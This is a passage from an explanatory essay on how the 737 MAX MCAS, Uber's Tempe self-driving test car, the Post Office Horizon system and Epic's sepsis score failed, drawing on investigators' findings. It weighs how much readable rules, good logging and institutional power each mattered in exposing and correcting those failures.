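Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash contains 89 findings and doesn't attribute the crash to any one cause, according to Bellamy (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that MCAS took its readings from one sensor and that the replacement sensor on this aircraft was badly calibrated. The first safety issue the FAA (2022) lists is the reliance on a single sensor. The next two are that MCAS repeated its command after each reset and that it could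 move the horizontal tail too far.

These are faults in the specification. It also relied on Boeing's assumption, based on FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response, combined with the repeated activations, turned out to be incorrect.

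The flight manual and the training left out MCAS, so the pilots couldn't have looked it up, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and limit its command so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

### One second without braking

In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, fixed rules made a learned component's errors worse. The test car's perception system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and rules then predicted where the object would go. Whenever the label changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and it didn't predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk.

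The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the vehicle hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
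| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
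| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The system tracked her for more than five seconds without ever labelling her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it also discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

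The delay at 1.2 seconds came from a rule about emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden increase in braking. To avoid reacting to false alarms, the system then held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

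The delay probably mattered less than the time lost before it, though it became the best-known detail of the crash. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Another rule restricted how quickly braking could build up, so if the car had braked immediately within its own limits, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later made that limit four times higher, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

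Uber also changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 software began braking more than four seconds before the moment of the original impact and avoided the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, including weak oversight of operators. People are bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and Uber relied on a single operator to do it. The company had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a test track, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

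### Errors in the Post Office's accounts

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK's Post Office. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, an appendix to Fraser's High Court judgment (2019), lists 29 entries dating from 1999 to 2018. Several couldn't affect a branch's accounts. One that could, the Callendar Square bug, had effects from 2000 to 2010. Another entry consists of faults that Fujitsu introduced while repairing earlier ones.

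In Dalmellington, a subpostmaster (the person who runs a local branch) recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon counted the delivery four times. Her branch then seemed to be £24,000 short. Nobody would dispute that the specification should require one delivery to count once. Thorough testing could have found this bug, and a proof like the one for the seL4 kernel could have ruled it out.

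People went to prison because the code was wrong and because of how the Post Office and the courts treated its output. The Post Office took the shortfalls as evidence of theft or false accounting, and around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. The law of evidence in England and Wales made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

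A subpostmaster had little chance of finding such evidence. In his main judgment (published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026), Fraser found that Horizon didn't alert its users to bugs, that some bugs went undiscovered for years, and that Fujitsu didn't keep full and accurate records of them. He called the first version "not remotely robust". He said the 2017 version was much better, partly because the Post Office had found and fixed faults in live use. By the end of September 2026, compensation had reached about £1.73 billion for more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

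### A weighted sum that missed most sepsis cases

People wrote the rules in all these systems. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, instead fitted its original sepsis score to patient records. The score used logistic regression, which has a readable form, to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The score ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, while Epic reported 76% to 83%. At the threshold the hospital used, the score flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about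 eight of them to find one case.

Hospitals couldn't take advantage of the model's simple form because Epic kept the details confidential. If doctors had been able to see the inputs, they might have questioned the use of antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises in response gives little warning.

Epic replaced the score in 2022 with another learned model. STAT, a health news site, reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The first two changes correct the model's inputs and what it was meant to predict, and a points table written by hand would have needed the same corrections.

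### Who could read the rule and who could stop it

Short rules did help people find the causes of these failures. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford says he warned about Robodebt's averaging in 2017, six years before the Royal Commission reported, and could hardly believe that the government was doing it. Anyone who knew the rule could find the error by hand. The FAA could list separate faults in the 737 MAX's logic, and Boeing could repair each one. Uber's rules were similarly easy to change once the company had looked at them. But the NTSB offers little explanation for the wrong labels beyond saying that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

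But good records seem to have mattered at least as much. The Tempe timeline exists because the car logged its labels, predictions and speed several times a second, and those logs covered the learned component as well as the rules. Horizon was ordinary code throughout, but its faults weren't properly recorded, so even the experts in court couldn't say how often it had corrupted a branch's accounts.

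Explicit rules also gave courts and officials something definite to compare with the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how Australian tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous cases. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. Holding individuals responsible has been much slower. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that police in the Horizon case were waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges, and that the report couldn't appear before September 2026. By law, the NTSB's accident investigations don't assign fault or blame either.

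These records give the least support to the claim that operators notice problems sooner when the rules are explicit. The tribunal decisions against Robodebt didn't stop the scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes writes that she had expected to uncover how such a "patently unreliable" method became part of a government scheme, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

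In July 2016, the Post Office's chief executive asked for an investigation into one subpostmaster's complaints about Horizon. The staff assigned to it were told to stand down the same day, and Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for that order. That month, the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described its IT as "not fit for purpose", while its lawyers wrote to the claimants that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of the shortfalls. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry later found that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees had known that Horizon Online, the version introduced in 2010, could show gains and losses that didn't exist.

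The people these systems harmed often couldn't see the rule. Michigan's auditor found that the unemployment agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The Lion Air pilots had never been told about MCAS, and subpostmasters saw only the total. Readable code helps only if someone who can read it also has the power and will to act on what it shows.

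### What inquiries leave uncounted

These cases can't show how often explicit code fails, because governments investigate disasters, not payroll programs that have paid everyone correctly for twenty years. Even the detailed records have gaps. Michigan's reviewers rechecked people whom the agency had accused but not people whom MiDAS had cleared, so the reversal rates don't measure how much fraud MiDAS missed. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that total is of little use without a count of the trips in which someone crossed the road in the dark.

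The records also can't show whether a learned component would have done better. A network trained on Michigan's earlier fraud findings would probably have reproduced the averaging, because those findings would have been its examples of fraud. A network in place of MCAS would have received the same false sensor reading. A model trained on weekly pay records might have avoided Michigan's mistake, but so might a hand-written rule that used the same records.
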